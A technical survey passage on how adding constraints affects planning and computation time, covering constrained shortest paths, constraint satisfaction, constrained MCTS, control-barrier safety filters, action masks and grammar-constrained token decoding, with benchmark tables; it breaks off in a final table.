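A planner often searches for a complete route or schedule before the agent takes its first step. Adding a constraint can make this search faster or slower. It removes branches, so the planner has less to examine, but it can also force the planner to keep several partial plans that reach the same place, when it could otherwise keep only the best one.

### Shortest paths with a fuel limit

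Suppose the van has 9 litres of fuel and must get from the depot to a port as quickly as possible. Every route passes through the same junction. From there, a hill road to the port takes 20 minutes and uses 5 litres, and a valley road takes 40 minutes and uses 3 litres. Four routes lead from the depot to the junction.

| Route to the junction | Time | Fuel | Planner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
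| Expressway | 15 min | 7 L | Discard: even the valley road would bring the total to 10 L |
| Main road | 20 min | 6 L | Keep |
| Lane | 30 min | 3 L | Keep |
| Through town | 35 min | 4 L | Discard: the lane is faster and uses less fuel |

Without the fuel limit, the planner would keep only the expressway, because arriving at the junction earliest is best whatever the van does next. With the limit, it has to keep both the main road and the lane, and extend each of them:

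- Main road and hill road: 40 minutes, 11 litres (too much)
- Main road and valley road: 60 minutes, 9 litres
- Lane and hill road: 50 minutes, 8 litres
- Lane and valley road: 70 minutes, 6 litres

The best plan takes the lane and then the hill road. A planner that had discarded the lane for being slower than the main road would have needed 60 minutes.

A partial plan dominates another if it reaches the same place and is at least as good in time and in every limited resource. The planner can safely discard dominated plans, but the number of undominated plans can double at every junction where the van can trade fuel for time. Every combination of choices may give a different total, as with the charges that doubled at each step, so 20 junctions could leave about a million undominated plans.

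Finding the best route is NP-hard even with a single limit, as the knapsack problem suggests. *Enhanced Methods for the Weight Constrained Shortest Path Problem* (Ahmadi, Tack and colleagues, 2022) traces the formal result to a 1980 paper by Handler and Zang. As with budgets, the worst case arises only when amounts are finely graded. If we measure the van's fuel in whole litres, a 9-litre limit leaves at most ten undominated partial plans per junction, one for each amount from 0 to 9.

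### What another limit adds

Modern planners for this problem use A\*, a search method that always extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total time. Ahmadi, Raith and Jalili (2025), in *Resource Constrained Pathfinding with A\*, and Negative Weights*, explain that with one limited resource, checking a partial plan for dominance takes constant time. Each new plan to reach a junction is no faster than the earlier ones, so the planner only has to compare its fuel use with the lowest so far. With limits on both fuel and tolls, one earlier plan may have the lowest fuel use and another the lowest tolls, so the planner may have to compare the new plan with a list of earlier ones.

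To discard hopeless plans early, the planner also needs the minimum time and the minimum amount of each resource required to reach the port from every place. With *m* limits, this takes *m* + 1 ordinary shortest-path searches. The method in *Resource Constrained Pathfinding with Enhanced Bidirectional A\* Search* (Ahmadi, Raith and colleagues, 2024) runs these searches from both ends of the route. If the least fuel needed to reach a town and continue to the port exceeds the limit, the planner deletes the town from the map. Checking each limit this way can shrink the map for later searches.

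The table gives average planning times on real road maps. The two methods ran on different machines, so the useful comparison is between each method's time with two limits and its time with three.

| Map | 2025 method, two limits | 2025 method, three limits | 2024 method, two limits | 2024 method, three limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1.4 s | 19.0 s | 1.8 s | 7.3 s |
| San Francisco Bay | 3.0 s | 35.7 s | 3.1 s | 11.7 s |
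| Colorado | 21.0 s | 118.3 s | 15.6 s | 76.7 s |

Adding the third limit multiplied the average search time by 4 to 14. One Colorado search with three limits reached the one-hour cutoff, so the Colorado average for three limits is slightly too low. The increase came mainly from difficult routes. On the New York map, the 2025 method's fastest search went from 0.06 to 0.08 seconds, while its slowest went from 46 seconds to 11 minutes.

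Search time also depends heavily on whether the limited resource conflicts with the goal. In real road data, short routes tend to be quick as well, so a good partial plan often dominates its rivals. Ahmadi and colleagues (2022) replaced the travel times with random numbers and kept the same journeys and equally tight limits. The total time for all searches rose from about 10 to 28 seconds on the New York map, and from 3.5 to 45 minutes on the Florida map. Every search had only one limit, so the number of constraints is a poor guide to search time.

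### Backtracking and propagation

In a constraint satisfaction problem, the planner must choose a value for each of several variables without breaking any rule. Suppose four deliveries each need a slot at 9, 10 or 11 o'clock, and deliveries that use the same loading bay can't share a slot. A backtracking program assigns one slot at a time. When a delivery has no slot left, the program returns to its last choice and tries another. In the worst case it tries every possible schedule, of which there are 81 for four deliveries and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

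Propagation reduces this work by removing values that no longer fit. Suppose all four deliveries use the same bay. Once the first has the 9 o'clock slot and the second has 10 o'clock, only 11 o'clock remains for the other two. Propagation assigns it to the third delivery, which leaves no slot for the fourth, so the program can backtrack without making a third choice.

The cost of each round of propagation is modest. With *A* slots, a rule that links two deliveries has *A*² pairs of slots to check. The program only needs to recheck the rule when one of the two deliveries loses a slot, which can happen at most *A* times for each. For *m* rules, a round therefore takes at most

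$$O(mA^3)$$

steps. For twenty deliveries with three slots and a rule for every pair, that is about 10,000 checks. The saving can be much larger, since ruling out one slot for the first delivery eliminates more than a billion schedules.

However, propagation does not find every dead end. In the four-delivery example, propagation removes nothing before the program makes its first choice, because any two deliveries can still fit, even though no schedule fits all four. An agent that used propagation alone to approve its actions could therefore enter a situation where it can no longer avoid violating a constraint.

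Simplifying a problem before searching can help even more. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, studied graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours. The delivery problem has the same form, with slots as colours. With three slots, a delivery that conflicts with at most two others can be set aside, because it will always fit in at the end. Setting it aside may leave another delivery with only two conflicts, which can then be set aside too. This rule and two similar ones were enough to solve, without any search, every "hard" graph that Cheeseman and colleagues had constructed by hand.

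### Hard problems between few constraints and many

Cheeseman and colleagues then generated random graphs, simplified them and measured how long a backtracking program took to colour them. The program finished quickly on graphs with few links, where almost any choice worked, and wrong choices failed early on graphs with many links. The hard graphs were in between, near the number of links at which random graphs stop having a solution, which for three colours was an average of about 5.4 links per point. These graphs have many colourings that almost work, so the program often detected a mistake only when it had nearly finished, and sometimes had to backtrack all the way to the beginning.

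A similar threshold occurs in logical formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the problem is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. A clause with three variables rules out one eighth of all settings. Twenty variables have about a million settings. On average, about 5,000 of these satisfy a random formula with 40 clauses, and about 24 satisfy one with 80. With 120 clauses the average is about 0.1, so most formulas have no solution.

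Cheeseman and colleagues found few hard formulas when they generated them at random, and could reliably produce them only by translating graph-colouring problems. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) showed that random formulas can be hard if the generator is chosen well. The hard cases again had an intermediate ratio of clauses to variables. AI researchers disagreed at the time about what NP-hardness meant in practice, and some argued that planners would have to give something up to run acceptably fast.

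These experiments show that search does not always get harder as constraints are added. Past the threshold, a search may be quick only because it soon proves that no plan exists, which is of little use to an agent. But the same pattern also appeared in graphs built to have a solution, where tight constraints helped the program find it by eliminating the alternatives.

Random problems are a limited guide to the rules that agents face. Designers usually try to leave at least one permitted action, such as stopping, so complying can be easy even when finding a good plan is hard. Some constraints are also difficult well away from the threshold. When Cheeseman and colleagues searched for round trips that visit every point once, search time grew exponentially with graph size even some distance from the peak. They suggest this is because the constraint involves every point at once, whereas a colouring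 rule involves only two. A budget for a whole task similarly links all of an agent's decisions.

Even for random formulas, the easy-hard-easy pattern is incomplete. In *The satisfiability constraint gap*, Gent and Walsh (1996) found that difficulty varies widely in a region with few constraints, where most formulas have solutions. Some formulas there were orders of magnitude harder than those at the threshold.

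### Constrained search when outcomes are uncertain

When actions have random outcomes, a plan has to cover many possible futures. The linear program for limits on averages does this, but it includes every state. In 2016, Trevizan and co-authors introduced i-dual, which starts with a small linear program around the initial state and gradually enlarges it. A heuristic, which is a quick estimate of the remaining cost, guides i-dual towards promising states, so it may not need to examine the rest.

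Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, present an alternative called CARL. It uses the Lagrangian method to solve a series of unconstrained problems, adjusting a penalty weight on each constrained quantity between solves. It then combines the best policies under the final weights into one that meets the limits. On the constrained problems it solved, CARL needed an average of 6.7 unconstrained solves and never more than 30. The extra time should be less than proportional to the number of solves, because each solve starts from the previous solution.

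CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 test problems within 30 minutes each, compared with 808 for the earlier methods. Most limits did not restrict the best plan. On average, fewer than one limit per problem had a penalty weight above zero, and never more than two did, although some problems had up to eight limits. But in some elevator-scheduling problems with several limits, CARL's usual method for adjusting these weights failed, and the slower fallback did not always finish in time.

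One set of tests shows both effects of constraints on search. A printer with unreliable parts has to print four pages, and the planner must keep the average number of part failures within a limit. The table gives the average planning time for one version of CARL and for i²-dual, a successor to i-dual. Each planner had 30 runs at each limit.

| Limit on average failures | CARL | i²-dual |
|---|---|---|
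| 0 | 271 s | 43 s |
| 0.2 | 863 s | 65 s |
| 0.4 | 564 s | 802 s (only 3 runs finished) |
| 0.6 | 255 s | No run finished |
| 0.8 | 267 s | No run finished |

i²-dual ran fastest with a limit of zero, which is a hard constraint. Its heuristic takes the limits into account, so a tight limit rules out much of the search. As the limit loosens, the heuristic becomes less informative and the search grows. CARL's heuristic doesn't use the limits, so a tight limit speeds it up less. All these times are for computing a complete plan, after which the agent only looks up its actions.

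### Monte Carlo tree search with cost limits

Monte Carlo tree search replans at every decision by simulating possible futures from the current state and recording the results in a tree. It concentrates on actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried, whereas sparse sampling tries every action equally often. Because the designer normally sets a time limit per decision, enforcing constraints tends to reduce the number of simulations rather than delay the agent.

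Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, compare three ways of keeping average costs within a limit:

- **CC-POMCP**, which Lee and co-authors introduced in 2018, puts a price on cost. According to *C-MCTS* (2023), it adjusts the price after every simulation.
- **RAMCP** ignores costs while it builds the tree, then solves a linear program over the tree to choose an action that respects the limit.
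- **Threshold UCT** stores a curve at each point in the tree, showing how much reward the agent can expect for each level of cost. It uses the curves both to guide the search and to choose the action.

The tests used mazes with gold and traps, and a simulation of driving in Manhattan. In the small mazes, with a limit of 10 milliseconds per decision, Threshold UCT completed 324 simulations and CC-POMCP 954. RAMCP completed 2,580, but it actually took about 26 milliseconds. Dividing the actual time by the number of simulations gives a fairer comparison:

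| Task | CC-POMCP | RAMCP | Threshold UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mazes | 11 µs | 10 µs | 31 µs |
| Large mazes | 19 µs | 54 µs | 50 µs |
| Manhattan | 1,450 µs | 1,330 µs | 1,410 µs |

The paper includes no run without constraints. The closest substitute is RAMCP in the small mazes, because it uses ordinary simulations. Compared with RAMCP, storing and updating the curves roughly triples the time per simulation, while adjusting a penalty weight adds little. In the large mazes, RAMCP loses its speed advantage because its linear program takes longer to solve on a bigger tree. In the Manhattan environment, the three methods take almost the same time, probably because simulating the traffic takes far longer than the constraint calculations.

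In the small mazes with traps that end the run, Threshold UCT kept its average cost within the limit in 75% of the settings tested, compared with 58% for CC-POMCP, even though it ran a third as many simulations. In Manhattan, CC-POMCP stayed within the limit more often by refusing almost all jobs, and Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much.

One reason for the difference is how the methods update the allowance. Suppose the van's tolls may average at most £20, and half the time it has to cross a £40 bridge. It can meet the limit only by spending nothing the rest of the time. CC-POMCP subtracts what the van has spent but does not account for which road it is on. It would therefore still allow £20 on the other road, for an overall average of £30. With accurate curves, Threshold UCT would allow £40 on the road with the bridge and nothing on the other.

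Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for any chosen tolerance, Threshold UCT exceeds the limit on the average by no more than that tolerance if it runs enough simulations per decision. This is weaker than a hard guarantee, and the number of simulations needed may be large. When the limit was zero, all three methods complied about equally often, because they only had to recognise whether an action carried any risk, not estimate how much. The tests had only one limit at a time. With several limits, each of Threshold UCT's curves becomes a surface that can have many more corners to store, whereas CC-POMCP needs only one more Lagrange multiplier per limit.

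Planners can also save time at each decision by estimating future costs in advance. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) describes a 2010 method by Undurti and How that searches to a fixed depth, then uses a cautious policy learned before deployment to estimate the remaining cost. If the estimate is too high, the planner drops the branch. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) trains a neural network to estimate the probability of breaking a constraint, the value of each situation and the most promising actions. The search can then be shallower and narrower, but the agent's compliance depends partly on the network's accuracy.

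## Correcting continuous actions with safety filters

A steering angle or a motor's thrust can take any value in a range, so a program can't check the possible actions one by one. A safety filter finds the safe action closest to the one the agent proposes, usually by solving a small optimisation problem at every decision. The time this takes depends mainly on the number of constraints and, if the filter predicts future states, on how far ahead it predicts.

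### Limiting how fast the safety margin shrinks

Many filters use a control barrier function *B*, which assigns a safety margin to each state. The margin is positive inside a safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. Suppose the state changes at the rate

$$\dot{s} = f(s) + G(s)\,a$$

where *f*(*s*) is the change that would happen anyway and *G*(*s*)*a* is the effect of the action. In the form used by Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, an action is allowed if

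$$\nabla B(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+G(s)\,a\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha\big(B(s)\big)$$

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The designer chooses α, an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin can therefore shrink quickly when it is large, but it cannot shrink on the edge of the region, so an agent that starts inside stays inside.

For example, let *B* be a robot's distance from a wall in metres, and let α(*B*) = *B* per second. The robot may approach the wall at up to 10 metres per second from 10 metres away, but at most 2 metres per second from 2 metres away. It can get arbitrarily close to the wall without touching it.

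The function *B* must leave at least one allowed action in every safe state. Distance to the wall alone doesn't meet this requirement for a vehicle that can't stop instantly. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, whose brakes slow it by 5 metres per second each second, needs 10 metres to stop. At 8 metres from the wall it can no longer avoid a crash, although its distance is still positive. A valid *B* would subtract the stopping distance from the distance to the wall. *B* must therefore already account for the dead ends that a shield finds by working backwards.

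The condition also has to hold at every instant, but a computer updates the action at intervals. Mestres and colleagues note that an agent could leave the safe region between updates, and they point to stricter versions of the condition that prevent this.

### From one constraint to several

With *m* barrier functions and a proposed action â, the filter solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{a}\ & \|a-\hat a\|^2\\
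\text{subject to}\ & \nabla B_i(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+G(s)\,a\big) \ge -\alpha\big(B_i(s)\big) \quad \text{for } i=1,\dots,m
\end{aligned}$$

This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in the action. The functions *B*ᵢ may be nonlinear, but once the agent has measured its state, each constraint has the form *p* · *a* ≤ *q*, where the vector *p* and the number *q* are known.

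With one constraint, the answer is a formula. If *p* · â ≤ *q*, the filter keeps â. Otherwise it moves the action straight back to the boundary:

$$a = \hat a - \frac{p\cdot\hat a - q}{\|p\|^2}\,p$$

Suppose the robot is 2 metres from a wall to the north-east, and the direction straight towards the wall has components 0.6 east and 0.8 north. The constraint is 0.6*a*₁ + 0.8*a*₂ ≤ 2, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the speeds east and north. The agent proposes 5 metres per second due east, which would bring the robot closer to the wall at 3 metres per second. This exceeds the limit by 1, so the filter subtracts (0.6, 0.8) and returns (4.4, −0.8), which makes the robot slow a little and veer south. The correction takes a few multiplications and one comparison.

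A second wall half a metre to the south would limit the southward speed to 0.5 metres per second. The corrected action moves south at 0.8, which is too fast. If the filter reduces only that speed to 0.5, the robot approaches the first wall at 2.24 metres per second, which breaks the first limit again. The filter therefore has to consider both constraints together. The closest action that satisfies them is (4, −0.5), where the two boundaries cross.

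When an action has two components, the safe action closest to the proposed one is either the proposal itself, a point on one boundary, or a corner where two boundaries cross. A third boundary would pass through the same corner only by coincidence. More generally, Mestres and colleagues point out that the number of constraints that bind at once is at most the number of components in the action, provided the binding constraints are independent of one another. The filter still has to evaluate every constraint, because that is the only way it can establish that, for example, a wall 100 metres to the west has no effect on the answer.

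### How time grows with the number of constraints

Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025) measured this growth on a simulated model car 16 centimetres long in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*. They cover the car with circles and require each circle to stay clear of the left and right edges of the road, so each circle adds two constraints. By their formula, a single circle must be 2.2 times as wide as the car, but each of three circles need only be 1.2 times as wide, so the extra constraints let the car use more of the road.

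The time to solve the quadratic program and the time to measure distances to the road's edges both grew roughly linearly as the number of circles rose from one to five. With three circles, and so six constraints, the computation took under 25 milliseconds per decision. The learned policy took less than 1 millisecond, which suggests that the filter took more than 20 times as long as the policy. The filter was still fast enough, because the car made a decision only every 50 milliseconds.

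Xu and colleagues deliberately used an undertrained policy. In half-minute runs on four road layouts, it averaged 7 to 29 collisions with the road's edges without the filter and none with it. However, the simulated car could brake at 40 metres per second squared, about four times the acceleration of gravity. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that under tight limits on the controls, a sudden narrowing of the road could leave the quadratic program with no solution. A faster solver would not help, because no action would satisfy all the constraints.

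Mestres and colleagues extend the formula for one constraint to any number of constraints. For any set of constraints that might bind, their formula gives a candidate action. The candidate is correct if it satisfies all the other constraints and if moving away from any of the boundaries into the allowed region would not bring it closer to the proposal.

The difficulty is finding the right set. With two action components, there are 211 possible sets of at most two constraints when there are 20 constraints, and 821 when there are 40. The number grows much faster when the action has more components. One of the paper's simulations has 72 constraints and three drones whose combined action has nine components, which gives up to about 100 billion sets. In tests on random problems, trying every set was faster than a standard solver when there were few constraints and many action components, and slower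 when there were many constraints and few components.

The filter can usually avoid this search because the state changes little from one decision to the next. Mestres and colleagues first test the set that was correct at the previous step, and look for a new one only if it fails. This always gives the same action as solving the quadratic program, and in their examples it reduced the number of searches by more than a factor of ten:

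| Simulation | Decisions | Searches for a new set |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with two controls | 3,000 | 8 |
| Three drones among 16 obstacles | 2,000 | 112 |

For the drones, the filter was on average 6.74 times faster than one that called the solver at every step. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in searches, probably because the filter still evaluates all 72 constraints each time. The slowest decisions still require a full solve, so the method helps less when every decision has a strict deadline. In the aircraft example, the researchers allowed constraint violations at a penalty so that the quadratic program always had a solution. The constraints were therefore not strictly hard, although the aircraft stayed within its operating limits.

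### Why the exact safe set becomes too hard to compute

A filter's guarantee depends on a valid barrier function or safe set, which the designer must find in advance. One approach divides each state variable into steps and works backwards from unsafe states, as when building a shield. With 100 steps per variable, two variables give 10,000 grid points and six give a trillion. Each drone above has twelve variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation), which would give 10²⁴ points.

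Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, report that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which finds the safe set by solving a differential equation on a grid, is typically limited to systems with fewer than six state variables. For linear systems, a program can avoid the grid by describing the set through its flat faces, but each round of the calculation may add many more faces. Wabersich and colleagues tried a standard method of this kind on a chain of five inverted pendulums, which has ten state variables, and it had not finished after 24 hours.

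They then approximated the set from the inside with a zonotope, a symmetrical shape that can be stored as a centre and a list of line segments. A ten-dimensional box, for example, has 1,024 corners but needs only ten segments. A zonotope with 50 segments took about one second to compute. The resulting filter took 3.4 milliseconds per decision on average, and the system made a decision every 100 milliseconds. Because the zonotope is smaller than the exact set, the filter may block some safe actions.

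When there are very few state variables, the designer can instead do almost all of the computation in advance. Wabersich and colleagues built a filter for an electric motor with two state variables, whose controller must act every 150 microseconds. They solved the quadratic program for every possible case before deployment, which divided the cases into 127 regions, each with a linear formula. The controller only has to find the right region and apply its formula, which takes at most 28 microseconds.

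Their filters also let the designer choose how early to intervene. A parameter *s* between 0 and 1 sets the largest fraction of the margin that the agent may use up in one step. At *s* = 1, the filter acts only when the next step would leave the safe set, while at *s* = 0.2 it begins to slow the agent's approach to the boundary much earlier. On the motor, changing *s* affected the filter's behaviour far more than its computing time, which averaged between 15 and 24 microseconds.

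### Filters that plan several steps ahead

A predictive filter can work without an explicit description of the full safe set. It needs only a smaller set in which the agent can remain safely, such as states close to standstill. At every decision, it looks for a plan of *k* actions that ends in this set and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. For a linear system this is

$$\begin{aligned}
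\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{k-1}}\ & \|a_0-\hat a\|^2\\
\text{subject to}\ & s_{i+1} = F s_i + G a_i \quad \text{for } i=0,\dots,k-1\\
& \text{every } s_i \text{ and } a_i \text{ within its limits}\\
& s_k \text{ in the smaller safe set}
\end{aligned}$$

The agent carries out only the first action, and the filter plans again at the next step. If the model is accurate, a plan always exists, because the agent can follow the rest of the previous plan and add one more action that keeps it in the smaller set. Bastani used the same argument for backup plans, but a predictive filter searches for a suitable plan instead of testing a fixed one, so it blocks fewer actions.

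Here the allowed plans for the next *k* steps form a convex region, meaning that any blend of two allowed plans is also allowed. The solver can therefore gradually improve a single plan instead of exploring separate branches, which avoids the exponential growth of a tree search. Each state depends directly only on the previous state and action. Solvers that use this structure work through the plan one step at a time, so each round of improvement takes time proportional to *k*. Solvers that don't use it take time proportional to *k*³ per round, so doubling the look-ahead makes each round take eight times as long.

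Wabersich and colleagues used such a solver to filter the steering of a simulated car with six state variables. The solver planned 80 steps (four seconds) ahead and took 5.95 milliseconds per decision. They also trained a neural network to estimate the safety margin directly. Testing 128 steering angles with the network took nearly as long, 5.47 milliseconds, though its running time is more predictable. The network's guarantee is weaker because the car may leave the safe set by an amount that depends on the network's error.

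A system that switches between modes is harder to plan for because its allowed plans no longer form one convex region. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (He, Alan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a building with four rooms, two of which have heaters. Heat flows more readily between a heater and its room when their temperatures differ by more than 5°C in either direction, so each heater has three modes and the pair has nine combinations. A standard predictive controller that looks 40 steps ahead needs a binary variable for each combination at each step, 360 in total. The solving time can grow exponentially with this number.

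The filter that He and colleagues propose chooses only the present action, then predicts what a fixed backup controller would do afterwards. It needs at most nine binary variables, regardless of the horizon. Each additional step adds constraints on the present action but no further choices, and in their tests the computing time grew roughly linearly with the horizon. The number of constraints can grow exponentially, but only if the predicted path repeatedly runs along a border between modes.

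Looking further ahead also makes the filter less cautious. He and colleagues tested this on an inverted pendulum with limits on its angle and speed. A filter with no look-ahead kept the pendulum at least 0.077 units inside the limits, while one that looked one second ahead let it come within 0.0007 without crossing them.

To reduce the computing time, He and colleagues consider only actions on the straight line between the backup action and the proposal. The backup action is always allowed, so the filter just has to find how far it can move towards the proposal before it reaches a limit. Suppose the backup controller would set both heaters to 20°C, the agent proposes 34°C and 30°C, and the safe maximums are 27°C and 28°C. The first limit allows half of the proposed change and the second allows four fifths. The filter therefore makes half of each proposed change and returns 27°C and 25°C.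 An exact filter would return 27°C and 28°C.

The approximation requires only simple arithmetic for each constraint. In the four-room example, it cut computing time by one to two orders of magnitude at every horizon tested, with slightly worse temperature control. The safety guarantee remains because the approximation never returns an action the exact filter would forbid.

### The extra time in training

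A deployed filter can often run during time that the agent would otherwise spend waiting. If a car makes a decision every 50 milliseconds, a 6-millisecond filter need not slow it down. A training simulator has no such pauses, so the same filter would add almost 17 hours over ten million training steps on one processor.

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an agent trained without the filter may learn to rely on actions that the filter blocks at deployment. They measured the training time for 10,000 steps of a pendulum task with two kinds of filter and three learning algorithms. Boundary projection, which returns the closest safe action, made training 4.5 to 5.1 times as long. The ray mask, which pulls every proposed action towards the centre of the set of safe actions so that the full range of proposals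 fits inside it, made training 7.5 to 9.9 times as long.

Projection requires solving one quadratic program per decision. The ray mask takes longer because it first has to find the centre of the set of safe actions, which is a harder optimisation problem, and then the edge of the set. Like Xu and colleagues, Walter and colleagues used a general-purpose tool to set up these problems, and they expect that custom solvers could reduce the overhead.

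The filter can also change how well the agent learns. Boundary projection raised the average pendulum score of PPO, a standard algorithm, from −596 to −10 because it kept exploration in useful states. It lowered the score of SAC, another standard algorithm, from −14 to −1,083. Both algorithms received no signal when the filter changed an action, and Walter and colleagues think SAC did worse because it relies on the probability of the action it chose.

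*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces the ray mask. An action mask restricts the agent to allowed actions before it chooses. Krasowski and colleagues had already applied masks to continuous actions, but only with a separate range for each component of the action. The 2024 paper extends them to any convex set, so the limit on one component can depend on the others. It also introduces two other masks. The generator mask represents the allowed actions as a zonotope, and the agent chooses how far to move along each of the zonotope's segments, so every choice is allowed. The distributional mask keeps the policy's original probabilities inside the allowed set and sets them to zero elsewhere. It selects an action with a random walk within the set.

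The table shows how many times longer training took with each mask.

| Task | Action components | Training time without a mask | Generator mask | Ray mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker (a point avoiding an obstacle) | 2 | 3 min | 16× | 19× | 36× |
| Drone in two dimensions | 2 | 63 min | 2.4× | 3.0× | 3.9× |
| Drone in three dimensions | 4 | 30 min | 3.1× | 4.1× | 6.3× |
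| Walker2D (a two-legged robot) | 6 | 21 min | 1.6× | 2.7× | about 170× |

In the first three tasks, most of the extra time goes to computing the set of allowed actions, which changes with the state. In Walker2D, the set is a fixed limit on total power, so the program can compute it once, and the generator and ray masks add relatively little time. The distributional mask is so slow there because its random walk takes *d*³ steps for an action with *d* components, which is 8 steps for two components and 216 for six. Stolz and colleagues estimated that a full training run with the distributional mask on Walker2D would take about 60 hours, and they left this combination out of their results.

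The relative increase in training time also depends on how fast training is without the constraint. The generator mask added 39 minutes to Seeker and 89 minutes to the two-dimensional drone task, but the relative increase was far larger for Seeker because its simple simulation makes unconstrained training fast.

Masking took extra time but made some tasks learnable. Without a mask, the agent learned nothing useful in the three-dimensional drone task or in Walker2D, where exceeding the power limit ended the run. When Stolz and colleagues let runs continue past the limit, the unmasked walker scored slightly higher than the one with the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions were within the limit.

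Training often runs thousands of simulations in parallel on graphics processors, where calling a quadratic-program solver for every action is especially slow. According to Mestres and colleagues, an earlier training method, CBF-RL, avoided the solver by always using a single barrier constraint, which needs only a formula. They instead reused the previous set of binding constraints, which let them train an agent in 4,096 parallel simulations with several obstacles. Each round of training was considerably faster than with a solver, and the advantage grew as they added obstacles.

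## Large action sets, language-model tokens and teams

An agent with *A* possible actions and *m* rules can find its allowed actions by testing every action against every rule, which takes *A* × *m* tests. With ten actions and twenty rules, that is 200 tests. But a language model chooses each token from a list of 100,000 or more, so twenty rules would require at least two million tests per token. A team of ten robots with five actions each has almost ten million joint actions and would need nearly 200 million tests for the same number of rules.

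### Checking every action or only the proposed one

Testing every action produces an action mask, which marks the allowed actions before the agent chooses. Krasowski and colleagues contrast masking with replacement, where a program tests only the action the agent proposes and substitutes a safe one if it fails. Replacement takes at most *m* tests, however many actions there are. Alternatively, the agent can propose another action after a failure. If a share *q* of its proposals pass, it needs 1/*q* proposals on average, and so at most *m*/*q* tests on average. This is less than the *A* × *m* tests for masking whenever *q* is above 1/*A*. With 100,000 actions and twenty rules, an agent whose proposals fail half the time needs about 40 tests instead of two million.

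Drawing again until an allowed action comes up gives each allowed action the same probability as masking does, because both methods leave the relative odds of the allowed actions unchanged. Replacing a forbidden action with an allowed one changes those odds, but doesn't necessarily hurt performance. In tests by Krasowski and colleagues on a pendulum and a quadrotor, replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms.

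Masking is better than checking proposed actions when the agent rarely proposes an allowed one, since checking might require many redraws. Masking can also cause less delay, even if it takes more computation. The mask depends only on the current state, so one processor can compute it while another is still working out which action the agent prefers, whereas a check can't start until the agent has proposed an action.

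### How a grammar limits the next token

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 about 152,000 and Gemma 3 about 262,000. If another program has to read a model's output, a developer can require the output to follow a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. The grammar of JSON, a common format for structured data, requires a matching closing bracket for every opening one. At each step, a grammar engine works out which tokens may come next and sets the probability of all others to zero.

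As with a safe set, the engine allows a token only if some continuation would complete a valid text. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that this rule guarantees the form of a finished text, but not that the model will finish or that the text will make sense. For example, a model can reach its length limit with a bracket still open.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) divides the time per token into running the model, updating the parser (the program that tracks which brackets and rules are still open), listing the allowed tokens, and applying the mask to the whole vocabulary. Enforcing the constraint adds the last three steps. Listing the allowed tokens can be especially slow if the engine has to try each token.

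*XGrammar* (2024) checks most tokens in advance. For each position in the grammar, it sorts tokens into those always allowed, those never allowed and those whose status depends on the context. Inside a quoted string, for example, the token "cat" is always allowed. A token made of a quotation mark and a closing square bracket ends the string and then closes a list, so it is allowed only if the string is part of a list. During generation, the engine tests only the context-dependent tokens, of which there were 1,134 for Llama 3.1 and JSON. Considering in advance what could follow the current rule reduced the number to 120, less than a thousandth of the vocabulary.

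Another engine, llguidance, arranges the vocabulary as a tree, so rejecting the beginning of a token rejects every token that starts the same way. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) sorts tokens much as XGrammar does, but skips part of the analysis to shorten the preparation.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Yongmin Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) eliminates the context-dependent group. The parser keeps its open brackets and rules in a list called a stack. Li and colleagues prove that, for each token, a finite automaton can read this stack and determine whether the token is allowed. Their program merges the automata for all tokens into one and stores a complete mask for each possible result. At each step it reads the stack once and fetches the matching mask, so the time does not depend on vocabulary size.

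### Time per token

The table shows how long four engines took to compute a mask in tests by Yongmin Li and colleagues. The GreatGramma engine groups tokens that the parser treats the same way and tests each group together.

| Engine | JSON, Llama 3 | JSON, Gemma 3 | Java, Llama 3 | Java, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 26 ms | 54 ms | 310 ms | 649 ms |
| GreatGramma | 8.6 ms | 26 ms | 21 ms | 43 ms |
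| llguidance | 0.07 ms | 0.07 ms | 1.4 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Stack classification | 0.002 ms | 0.002 ms | 0.002 ms | 0.002 ms |

Gemma 3's vocabulary has about twice as many tokens as Llama 3's. For Java, the larger vocabulary roughly doubled XGrammar's and GreatGramma's times and raised llguidance's by a third.

XGrammar's developers report much shorter times for their own software. In tests also on JSON, *XGrammar-2* (Linzhang Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.05 milliseconds per mask for a version that prepares everything in advance and 0.13 milliseconds for the finished engine. The two teams used different grammars and software versions, so it is unclear how fast XGrammar would be on a new task.

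Whether these times matter depends on the model. The next table gives the average time per token on one graphics card, calculated from the output rates that Linzhang Li and colleagues report.

| Model | One request at a time | 128 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 ms | 0.11 ms |
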